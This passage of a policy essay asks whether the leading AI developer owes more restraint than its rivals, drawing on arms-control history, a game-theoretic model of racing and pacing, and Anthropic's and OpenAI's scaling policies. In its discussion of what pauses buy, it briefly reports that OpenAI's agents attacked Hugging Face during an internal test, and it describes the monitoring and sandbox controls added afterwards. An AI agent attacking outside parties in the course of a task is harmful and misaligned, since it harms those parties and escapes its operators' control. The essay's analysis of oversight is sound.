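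President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. Eight weeks later the Americans, the British and the Soviets signed a partial test ban. His promise doesn't fully explain the treaty, since the three had been negotiating for years, both superpowers had recently finished large series of tests, and the public was alarmed about fallout. The treaty left out underground tests because, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out, nobody could detect them reliably from a distance. The article adds that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. An AI company that slows down therefore needs observers inside its facilities, or its rivals will not know that it has slowed down.

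Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks looks like one of Osgood's first steps. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) recounts that Amodei called it "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead and nearly half of a three-month one. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, at a time when Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks.

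Other facts make the sacrifice look smaller. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors apparently did not expect a heavy loss, though they may have been reacting to something else, since the shares had fallen below their issue price the week before.

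Rivals also need to know that the company chose the sacrifice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice for reasons outsiders can't easily see. If a company would have had to delay anyway, because it lacked chips or its security wasn't ready, the delay reveals nothing about its intentions. Amodei denies that an incident forced the delay, but rivals have only his word for it. The delay is still better evidence than the September essay, but six weeks is too short to rule out that the company accepted it to gain a reputation for caution.

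### Two offers to disarm

Governments have made offers of this kind with much more at stake. On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington Naval Conference by proposing that the United States scrap 30 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) totalling 845,740 tons. He asked Britain to scrap 583,375 tons and Japan 448,928, and he named the ships each country would scrap. In February 1922 the three countries, with France and Italy, signed a treaty that fixed the ratio of American, British and Japanese capital ships at 5:5:3.

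Hughes offered more than he asked of anyone else, about 45% of the three countries' total. But 618,000 of the American tons belonged to 15 ships still under construction, which he counted at their finished weight. The sacrifice was real, since the United States had spent more than $330 million on these ships, but it was smaller than it sounded because Congress was increasingly unwilling to pay to finish them.

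Britain still had a larger fleet than the United States, so the United States was not simply the leader, though it was on course to overtake Britain. The offer was very believable to Britain because it meant a richer rival would give up the chance to pass it and settle for equality. The same plan froze Japan at three-fifths of the American level. Japan accepted partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. Some Japanese officers never stopped resenting the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

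Several other things helped. The war had left Britain deep in debt, and Japan's navy was consuming about a third of the national budget, so all three governments wanted to save money. Battleships are hard to hide, which made cheating difficult. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams, so Hughes knew that Tokyo would accept the lower ratio if he held out for it. His opening offer probably made agreement quicker and harder to refuse in public, but those governments already had good reasons to agree.

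In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed what became known as the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after an adequate system of control was working.

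This order favoured the leader. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. Even after the Americans gave those up, their scientists would have known how to build more. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with an immediate ban, the destruction of all existing bombs within three months, and controls to be settled later. That would have disarmed the only country with bombs before anyone could check that others were not building them. Each side asked the other to take the risk first. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition then blocked it in the Security Council.

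The United States could have shown its sincerity by making a larger sacrifice. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and could have stopped making more while the talks lasted. Instead it exploded two at Bikini Atoll that July. But it is far from clear that a pause would have worked. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, his spies had supplied much of the design, and he had little wish to admit foreign inspectors. He might have refused any offer that left him without a bomb. Even so, Washington would have learned something from a pause, because a rival reveals its intentions when it gives nothing in return for a real concession.

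AI is more like nuclear weapons than battleships, because it may give the winner a decisive advantage and the work is easy to hide. The order of the steps is therefore especially important. A leader that gives up nothing until its rivals have submitted to checks is asking for the kind of trust that Baruch failed to get.

### The charges of 2026

Amodei's September essay quickly drew the charge from China that it was meant to freeze the leader's advantage in place. *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that an editorial in the state-run *Global Times* used the phrase "Cold War playbook" and that the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering". The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's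 AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

A *Global Times* commentary, republished by Beijing Daily as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), complains that Amodei would first choke off China's progress to widen the gap and only then negotiate a joint slowdown, with conditions. Amodei did ask Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones.

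For China, that is a worse offer than "all stop where they stand", because it would slow the follower more than the leader. China is right that a country interested only in staying ahead would make the same offer. But Amodei's fears may still be sincere. He says openly that he thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and someone who believes that has a reason to support chip controls apart from Anthropic's profits. The Chinese critics aren't neutral either, since a follower gains if the world comes to see the leader's caution as a trick. Their charge also concerns only the part of the plan that deals with China, so it is no reason for OpenAI or Google to reject a common standard among American companies.

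Some Western critics made the opposite charge. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. If the leader slows and the follower doesn't, the follower gains. Amodei's answer to that is chip controls, but they may be the wrong answer. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to get past. In the model, this ends when the follower comes to expect a greater loss from catastrophe, rather than when its supply of chips is cut. If that is right, a leader that shared alarming test results with its rivals might do more for restraint than one that tried to cut off their chips. In September, China agreed to an incident-reporting hotline with the United States, which requires neither country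 to give up its place in the race.

Another complaint is that pacing protects the incumbents as a group. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules written for laboratories with many lawyers would let those laboratories keep competitors out. Economists have worried about this since George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to capture the regulation meant to control them. The leading developers also have a commercial motive. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both trying to dominate the market before going public.

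This suspicion is harder to dispel than the one about the leader's rank. A leader that waits for its nearest follower gives up its advantage over that company, but both may still be safe from a newcomer. Altman's support for Amodei is no evidence against the charge, because OpenAI is also one of the leading companies. Terms that bind only companies at the frontier and leave a newcomer free to reach the same capability limit would be evidence against it. A rule that made reaching that limit expensive, for example by demanding costly audits of small developers, would deserve Le Pogam's suspicion.

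### Who is entitled to set the pace

OpenAI raised a different objection in a report published in June 2026, the day before Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a pause. It said that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised a similar concern about Amodei, whose company he thought was winning the race, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. One of the Chinese terms for talks with the United States was that the line "must be drawn jointly by all participating parties", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*.

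This objection concerns the leader's standing, meaning its right to settle the matter for other people, and it doesn't depend on the leader's motives. Even a company with entirely good motives would have no right to decide how fast a technology that affects everyone should develop, and a selfish company could still propose fair terms. Making a sacrifice may show that the leader is sincere, but it doesn't answer the objection because it can't give the leader authority.

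The best reply is that proposing terms differs from deciding them, because everyone else remains free to change them, reject them or offer better ones. That is roughly what happened to Amodei's second essay. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar responded by promoting a bill to ban superintelligent AI. OpenAI's own conduct fits the distinction, since its chief scientist proposed limits for the whole industry five months after the company's June report.

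The objection doesn't count against unilateral restraint either, because a company that delays its own training run decides only its own pace. If no single laboratory should determine the speed of the frontier, the objection also applies to a leader that races, because it sets the pace for everyone without asking them.

Still, proposing terms can come close to deciding them. Whoever writes the first draft influences which options people discuss, and legislators who know less about the technology than the company does may adopt its draft with few changes. A leader can reduce this influence by publishing the evidence behind its terms and by inviting rivals and independent researchers to write alternatives. The objection is strongest against the second step of Amodei's plan, the agreement among companies on limits to progress. The companies would then be deciding on limits that customers, smaller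 developers and the public would have to live with but had no part in setting. OpenAI's June position seems right for that step, and a government should approve the terms before they bind anyone.

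## The safety buffer, and whether spare time must be spent on caution

A company three months ahead of its nearest follower can stop for two months and still be in front when it starts again. If the follower stops for two months instead, it falls from three months behind to five. This difference is the basis of the second argument for a special duty:

1. Every developer has a pro tanto duty to test, secure and understand a dangerous system before it builds a more dangerous one.
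2. The less a duty costs someone, the harder it is for them to refuse it.
3. The leader can slow down for a while without losing first place, so caution costs it less than it costs anyone else.
4. So the leader has a stronger duty than the others to slow down.

Unlike the leverage argument, the safety buffer argument doesn't depend on rivals responding, because the leader has its spare months even if rivals ignore the leader. It also supports unilateral restraint rather than a proposal, since any developer can propose restraint, but only one with a lead can restrain itself alone and stay first.

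If the danger comes mainly from the most capable AI system, a pause by the leading developer reduces it in a way that a follower's pause can't.

The third premise is the weakest, because a company can keep first place and still lose a lot of money. The leader loses little until the follower catches up if customers just buy the best system, but it starts losing money as soon as its lead shrinks if they pay more for a bigger advantage. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as claiming that Anthropic has at times given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Giving up part of a lead is a sacrifice only if a larger lead is worth more than a smaller one.

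### How long a lead lasts

Capability is again measured in months of progress at full speed, and the leader starts *L* months ahead. If the leader slows to a fraction *v* of full speed while the follower continues at full speed, the gap shrinks by 1 − *v* months every month, so the lead lasts *L* / (1 − *v*) months.

During that time the leader advances by *v* × *L* / (1 − *v*). At full speed it would have advanced by *L* / (1 − *v*). The difference is *L*, whatever the value of *v*. However the leader spends its lead, the frontier ends up *L* months behind where it would have been. With a lead of three months:

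| | Leader stops (*v* = 0) | Leader goes at half speed (*v* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Months until the follower draws level | 3 | 6 |
| Leader's progress in that time | 0 | 3 |
| Progress it would have made at full speed | 3 | 6 |
| Delay to the frontier | 3 | 3 |

At 90% of full speed the lead would last two and a half years, and the frontier would still be only three months late.

Once the follower catches up, it pushes the frontier forward at full speed whatever the former leader does. If the former leader keeps waiting, it becomes a follower, and its waiting no longer delays anything. So the buffer argument can justify a limited pause but not an open-ended one. A company that wants to be sure of staying first can pause for even less time. If it has a three-month lead and keeps one month in reserve, its safety buffer is two months.

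The limit is looser if the follower slows down too, perhaps because it has less to copy from the leader's releases. If the follower drops only to 80% of full speed while the leader goes at half speed, the gap shrinks by 0.3 months a month. A three-month lead then lasts ten months, and the frontier ends up five months behind where it would have been at full speed.

### A model in which the leader waits

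The arithmetic gives the length of the delay but not whether a company would ever choose it. Two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied when profit-seeking firms would slow down without any government making them. Their model has four parts:

1. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment.
2. A *safety threshold*, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a constant speed *g*. This is less than 1, so a racing firm outpaces safety.
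3. A catastrophe can happen only while the capability frontier is above the threshold. The *hazard*, or rate at which catastrophe threatens, stays the same or rises as the frontier gets further above it. A follower adds no danger as long as it stays behind.
4. A firm's profit grows with its own capability, at rate *α*, and shrinks with its rival's, at a lower rate *β*. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits for good.

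Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing. In the first, both firms always race. In the second, which they call *pacing*, the follower races until it catches up. The leader may also race for a while, but it then stops at a time it chooses and waits. If it is exactly on the safety threshold, it can keep moving at the threshold's speed instead. Once the firms are level, both wait for the threshold to reach them and then advance with it.

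Odd as it seems, this plan for restraint has the follower race, because the follower does no harm while it is behind, and the sooner it catches up, the sooner the leader's wait ends. In effect, the leader uses up its lead to reach the point where both can hold back as equals.

Either way of playing is an *equilibrium* if neither firm would gain by abandoning it. Which of them are equilibria depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as profitable as it is under the actual, possibly rising, one. The example column uses values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5:

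| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level on the threshold can't keep pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not |

Two firms that pace together each give up 1 − *g* of speed. That extra speed would have raised both firms' profits at rate *α* − *β*, so pacing lasts only when the hazard outweighs that gain. The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. If this firm slows down, it gives up the whole return on its own progress, *α*, and still suffers the loss from its rival's progress. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only at a higher hazard.

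Faster safety research helps. In the example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that move at the speed of safety no longer give up much.

The middle regime resembles the assurance game, since each firm will hold back if it expects the other to. In the top regime, the leader gains from a short period of caution even if its rival never slows down, so self-interest is enough to make it give up some of its lead.

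A "low" hazard in this model can still be frightening. The example has a discount rate of 3, so future profits lose half their present value every 0.23 units of time. With a constant hazard just below the lower cutoff, both firms would race despite an 11% chance of catastrophe in each such period. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted others' losses. A moral duty to count those losses would therefore matter most below the lower cutoff, where self-interest leads both firms to race.

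### What the leader risks by waiting

In the middle regime, the leader's decision depends on what the follower does after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader that is on the safety threshold, with a lead of 0.1 and an effective hazard of 0.9. If it slows to the threshold's speed, the lead lasts 0.1 / (1 − 0.5), or 0.2 units of time.

Suppose the follower catches up and keeps racing, so the leader starts racing again. The leader has had a short period of safety but lost its lead. It would have done better to race from the start, with future profits worth 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit instead of 0.3396.

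The leader loses only about 1.5% if it slows down and the follower doesn't reciprocate. If the follower does reciprocate, slowing down is worth about 0.370 by Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, which is 7% more than racing. We can apply the earlier formula for how confident a developer must be, *a* / (*a* + *g*), where *g* again stands for the gain from joint restraint. The loss *a* is 0.0052 and the gain is 0.0251, so slowing down is the better bet if the chance that the follower will reciprocate is above about 17%. This goes a step beyond Fudenberg and Koh's own analysis, because the firms in their model know each other's strategies and don't have to guess. But it suggests that a developer can use a short lead to find out whether a rival is willing to cooperate, and lose little if it isn't.

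A longer lead is a different matter. If caution were cheaper for a developer that is further ahead, slowing down should become more attractive as the lead grows. In this example the opposite happens, even with a follower that is certain to reciprocate:

| Lead | Value of slowing down at once | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 |

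A leader that is further ahead has to wait longer for the follower. While it waits, its own progress is slow and the follower's progress reduces its profits, and the benefit of joint restraint comes later. With a lead of 0.3, it would rather race than slow down immediately.

This happens because the model has no bonus for being first. A given loss of capability cuts profits by the same proportion whether a company leads or trails, so the leader, which earns more, loses more money. If a company cared only about its rank, a long lead would let it be cautious with little risk of losing its place. Real companies probably care about both rank and profit. The claim that the leader has the least to lose is therefore an assumption about the market that its supporters have to defend.

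Unfortunately, the model also implies that the leader never stops if the frontier is far enough above the safety threshold, because safety would take too long to catch up and the hazard would continue throughout the wait. Closer to the threshold, the leader may race a little first and then pause. A self-interested leader may therefore use its buffer for caution only when safety is not too far behind.

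### Progress that rivals can't see

In the model so far, each firm can see exactly how capable the other is. But AI companies often have stronger internal systems than any they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A rival can see the capability only once it is deployed.

Suppose both firms are level and pacing, and each has promised to race permanently if it sees evidence that the other has sped up. A firm that cheats can race undetected for the whole detection lag, which gives it a lead equal to the lag times 1 − *g*. If the lag is four months and safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5), the cheating firm is two months ahead before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't win back those two months.

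Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, and above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag. In between, there is a longest lag that it can survive. Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for this, and the table applies it to the same example, with the hazard constant whenever the frontier is above the threshold:

| Hazard | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
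| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

The lags are in the same units of time as the leads above. At a hazard of 0.6, a lag of 0.1 is too long. At a hazard of 0.9, firms can tolerate a lag six times as long, because a cheat's lead is worth less when a catastrophe is likely to destroy it.

So a leader has less reason to give up its lead if it can't see what the follower is building. It might wait until the two appear level and then discover that the follower had passed it weeks earlier. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in each company could shorten or remove the lag. That is another reason to value the first step of Amodei's plan, though evaluators won't shorten the lag if they have to keep each company's progress secret from its rivals.

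### Promises that depend on position

Anthropic has written a version of the buffer argument into company policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to reduce its own risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The February 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, added an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

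Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, applies the first of these when the company has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

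This promise is very close to a duty to spend only the safety buffer on caution. It ends when the lead does, as the arithmetic suggests it should. But the policy doesn't define a "significant" lead in months, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has one.

The bar for "highly capable" is also high. The model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or automated research must plausibly have helped to double the pace of AI progress. METR's finding that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed seems close to the second test, although METR's measure of progress may differ from the policy's.

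Anthropic also promises to match or exceed its competitors' precautions, and to delay until it can, if every competitor that has such a model or will soon have one can show that it has contained the risk. Neither commitment promises a delay if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic explains that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

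Anthropic can still choose to slow down in that case. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and added in the July text that it would "strongly consider" one. The November delay looks like a use of that freedom.

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In his own post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected the retreat from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone.

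The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of capability, whether or not the company is ahead of its competitors. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but it must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, admit the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

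The two policies differ most when nobody knows how far rivals have got. Anthropic promises to delay only when it has clear evidence that it is ahead, while OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place until it has firm evidence that a rival has dropped its own. OpenAI's rule is therefore stricter under uncertainty, but it slows OpenAI down only if the safeguards aren't ready in time. OpenAI also said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

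Some safety researchers also make plans that depend on the leading developer using its lead to slow down. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a "Plan C", which assumes that "a responsible AI company is in the lead" and that its leadership would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of AI systems taking over. If the actual leader is unwilling to slow down, or its lead is shorter than several months, people who want to reduce the risk will need another plan.

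### A tax on success

A company that has to give up its lead each time it earns one may feel that the rule unfairly punishes it for being good at its job. There is also a practical worry that careless developers will tend to end up in front if only careful ones spend their leads on caution.

A duty that depends on having a lead also gives companies a reason to deny having one. GovAI reports a similar criticism of Anthropic's old policy, that the company had an incentive not to find a model dangerously capable because that finding would have triggered expensive precautions or even a pause.

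The complaint about fairness is the weaker of the two. A leader that spends three months on caution keeps its staff, its customers and the profits it has already made. Some developers also defend racing by arguing that a responsible company needs to be ahead to have time for safety, so they can hardly object when others expect them to use the time for that.

A lower reward for being first may even be welcome, since the size of the reward is part of what drives the race. But this works only if the reward is lower for every developer that takes the lead. A moral duty restrains only the leaders who care about it, and a careless company that overtakes one of them will ignore it. That is a good reason to put the rule into law, for instance by requiring a waiting period for every developer whose model advances the frontier. Until a government does so, a careful leader has a reason not to spend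 its whole lead on caution, and the reason is stronger if its nearest follower is reckless.

### More than a fair share

The leader might also object that every developer benefits if nobody causes a catastrophe, so one developer shouldn't have to bear the burden alone. The philosopher Liam Murphy defended a limit of this kind on the duty to help others in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He treats that duty as a shared project and argues that if some people don't do their part, the rest don't have to sacrifice more than they would have if everyone had.

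This limit would shrink the leader's duty but not remove it. Suppose the leader is three months ahead, and loses one unit of value for each month of progress it gives up and another for each month of lead. If all developers pause for three months, the leader keeps its lead and loses three units. If it pauses alone, it loses two units a month, so it has lost three units after a month and a half. On Murphy's view it could then start again, with half its lead left. The numbers are invented, but on this reasoning any leader that would accept a mutual pause would owe at least some unilateral caution.

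David Miller reached a related conclusion in "Taking Up the Slack?" (2011). He holds that people who have done their fair share are not required by justice to do the share of those who refused, though they may have other good reasons to do it. The refusers remain responsible for what they left undone.

Anja Karnein argued against such limits in 2014. In her view, the unfairness is between those who help and those who don't, and the person who needs help shouldn't suffer for it. Suppose two swimmers are drowning and one of two lifeguards walks away. The remaining lifeguard has every right to be furious with her colleague, but after saving one swimmer, she should also save the other if she can do so safely.

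A more basic reply is that much of the leader's caution isn't help. A driver who keeps to the speed limit is avoiding a danger she would otherwise create, not doing a favour for the people who speed, and the limit binds her even if every other driver ignores it. A company that holds back a system it can't control is in the same position. Its fair share includes not endangering people with its own products, however many months that takes.

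The fair-share objection is stronger once the follower has caught up. If the follower then builds the system the leader declined to build, a leader that remains paused gives up more and more because of the follower's choice, and the frontier still advances. The objection also applies to work that benefits everyone, such as developing safety tools and giving them to competitors. Followers ought to share the burden of that work.

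### What the time buys

A three-month delay is worth very little if nobody uses it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the safety threshold rises at the same speed whether or not anyone pauses. But a pause could make it rise faster, if engineers move from building models to securing them, or more slowly, if safety researchers need newer models to study.

Even steady progress on safety may not be enough. Suppose the frontier is four months' worth of capability above the safety threshold, and safety work raises the threshold by half a month's worth each month. A three-month pause would raise it by one and a half months' worth, leaving the frontier two and a half above it. Closing the whole gap would take eight months, but the leader has only a three-month lead.

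It also matters when the leader uses its spare time. If it goes at half speed for six months, the frontier stays four months above the threshold throughout. If it stops for three months instead, that distance falls to two and a half months, then climbs back to four by month six as the follower, which has caught up, keeps advancing. The frontier ends up in the same place, but the total danger is lower because the frontier was closer to the threshold in between. That favours stopping early. However, the model leaves out the possibility that a leader may learn more from each month of study if it saves its delay for a later, more alarming system.

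The pauses of 2026 produced some safety work. Anthropic's November delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That count doesn't show how many of the issues were serious, or how many the company would have fixed without the delay.

OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks in the summer on the models it was preparing to release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used the time to strengthen the isolated environments in which it trains models and to monitor more of their activity. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. But the company had just found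 that its agents had attacked another company, and it had a duty to fix that whether or not it was in the lead. The episode is therefore evidence that a pause can be useful, but not that a lead creates a duty to pause.

Existing systems may be the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a frontier above the safety threshold keeps creating risk during a pause, because the system that caused the risk still exists. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test inside OpenAI, so delaying the next model's training would not have stopped them.

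To guard against that kind of danger, a developer has to restrict what it has already built. After the attack, OpenAI suspended the use of its frontier models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then let the jobs resume one by one under stricter controls. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its frontier models that involved tools. Anthropic paused general releases and also postponed full internal use of a frontier model, The Straits Times reported.

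## Causal responsibility, and whether the leader owes more for driving the race

A company that restricts a dangerous system it has already built is cleaning up after itself. Many people reason in the same way about the whole race, and conclude that the leader should deal with the problem because the leader made it. But they may mean any of three things by this:

- The leader builds the most dangerous systems (the *danger claim*).
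- The leader's progress makes its rivals hurry (the *pace claim*).
- The leader started the race (the *origin claim*).

The claims about origin, danger and pace can apply to three different companies. Suppose company A started the race with a product that everyone copied, company B now has the most capable system, and company C, in third place, alarms the others by releasing something new every few weeks. The origin claim is then true of A, the danger claim of B and the pace claim of C. Only the danger claim follows from being in front now, and only if danger rises with capability, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It might not, because a weaker system with careless safeguards could do more harm than a stronger one under close watch.

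The real race has several possible starting points. Demis Hassabis and his co-founders set up DeepMind in 2010 to build general-purpose AI, and Google bought it in 2014. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly so that Google would not be the only company to build such AI. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Amodei had led research at OpenAI while it built GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and then left to co-found Anthropic. Whether Anthropic's founders now bear part of the responsibility for what OpenAI did while they worked there depends on whether responsibility follows people or stays with companies.

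### Polluters and beneficiaries

The idea that those who cause a problem should deal with it is most familiar from environmental policy, where it is called the *polluter pays principle*. According to the Blog of the APA's *Introducing Climate Ethics* (2021), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed in November 1974 that its members adopt this principle for some mix of the costs of preventing, controlling and compensating for pollution. The inclusion of prevention matters for AI because the catastrophe people fear hasn't happened. A developer could owe something for creating a danger before anyone is hurt.

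Philosophers have objected to making polluters pay because some polluters are dead and others could not have known they were doing harm. Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, answers the second objection with an example. Suppose someone treads on a spot and this harms people on the other side of the world, which nobody could have known would happen. Caney thinks it would be unfair to make her pay for all the harm, but that if she gained from treading there, she should pay an amount that corresponds to her gain.

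Google's researchers could hardly have foreseen in 2017 that the transformer would lead to a dangerous race. But Google has since earned money from language models, so under Caney's rule it owes something for that early contribution. Ignorance does not excuse recent work, because in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

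Some philosophers prefer the *beneficiary pays principle*, on which people who gained from a harmful activity should help deal with the harm even if they didn't take part. For AI, this would extend the duty to Nvidia, which sells the chips, and to followers that built on methods the leader published. The leader itself might owe little, since a company can have the best model and still lose money.

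Caney keeps the polluter pays principle but thinks it is insufficient on its own. It doesn't cover the emissions of people who have died, or warming that humans didn't cause, and he would not make poor people pay for emissions they need for a decent life. A struggling AI company can't claim that last exemption, because its investors can lose their money and still live decently. He wants the wealthy to cover the remainder, a duty based on capacity like the one in the leverage argument. But he would ask more of people whose wealth came from endangering the climate than of equally rich people whose wealth did not, because only the second group can say they came by it justly. Likewise, a developer that got ahead by skipping safety tests would have weaker grounds to object to using up its lead on caution than one that got ahead through better research.

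### What governments have said about their own part

Governments wrote a duty to lead into the 1992 United Nations climate convention. Under Article 3.1, countries should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should therefore "take the lead in combating climate change" (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*). In the preamble, they noted that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions (UNFCCC, *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*).

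So the article bases the duty on both contribution and capacity, and countries could agree to it without agreeing on which mattered more. At the Rio summit that June, the United States cited its industrial development, wealth and expertise in accepting a leadership role under a very similar principle in the Rio Declaration, but it rejected any reading that implied liability.

To "take the lead" in combating climate change also means cutting emissions, and the United States soon resisted doing that without developing countries. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that set new limits for developed countries but not for developing ones. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which bound only developed countries.

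Two statements about nuclear weapons come closer to asserting a duty to speak first. On 15 November 1945, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued a declaration on atomic energy. They place responsibility for controlling the new discoveries on "the whole civilized world", but add that their own progress in the "development and use of atomic energy" obliges them to "take an initiative in the matter" (Truman Library, 1945).

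The three leaders based their duty to take the initiative on being ahead together, and didn't say they had done anything wrong. They were writing only three months after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so "use" could be read as an admission, but the word "progress" counts against that, and they also apply the phrase "use of atomic energy" to peaceful purposes. Attlee later told Truman that the three governments took the initiative because they stood "on a special relationship to one another in this field", according to Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*.

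They proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy, where Baruch presented his plan the following June. They also offered to exchange basic science with any country that fully reciprocated, but said they would keep the industrial methods secret until there were enforceable safeguards.

In *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic*, Obama (2009) links responsibility to a past act much more clearly. He said that "as the only nuclear power to have used a nuclear weapon", the United States had "a moral responsibility to act". Russia had more warheads in total at the time, so this responsibility did not depend on having the largest arsenal. It also could not pass to another country that built more bombs, whereas a duty based on being ahead can pass to a new leader.

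However, Obama said the responsibility was to act. He said only "we can lead it; we can start it" about going first, which is a claim about ability. He promised to negotiate cuts with Russia and to keep an effective arsenal as long as nuclear weapons existed. The treaty that followed in 2010 limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

Politicians choose their words for many reasons, so neither statement proves that past actions create duties. But both show that leaders of powerful countries have found the idea natural enough to say in public, at least as a reason to offer talks.

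### Would a rival have done it anyway?

Climate negotiators can assign responsibility by counting tonnes of carbon dioxide, because a tonne does about the same damage whoever emits it. We need another method for AI, because once one company has built a system that can attack power grids, a second such system may add little danger.

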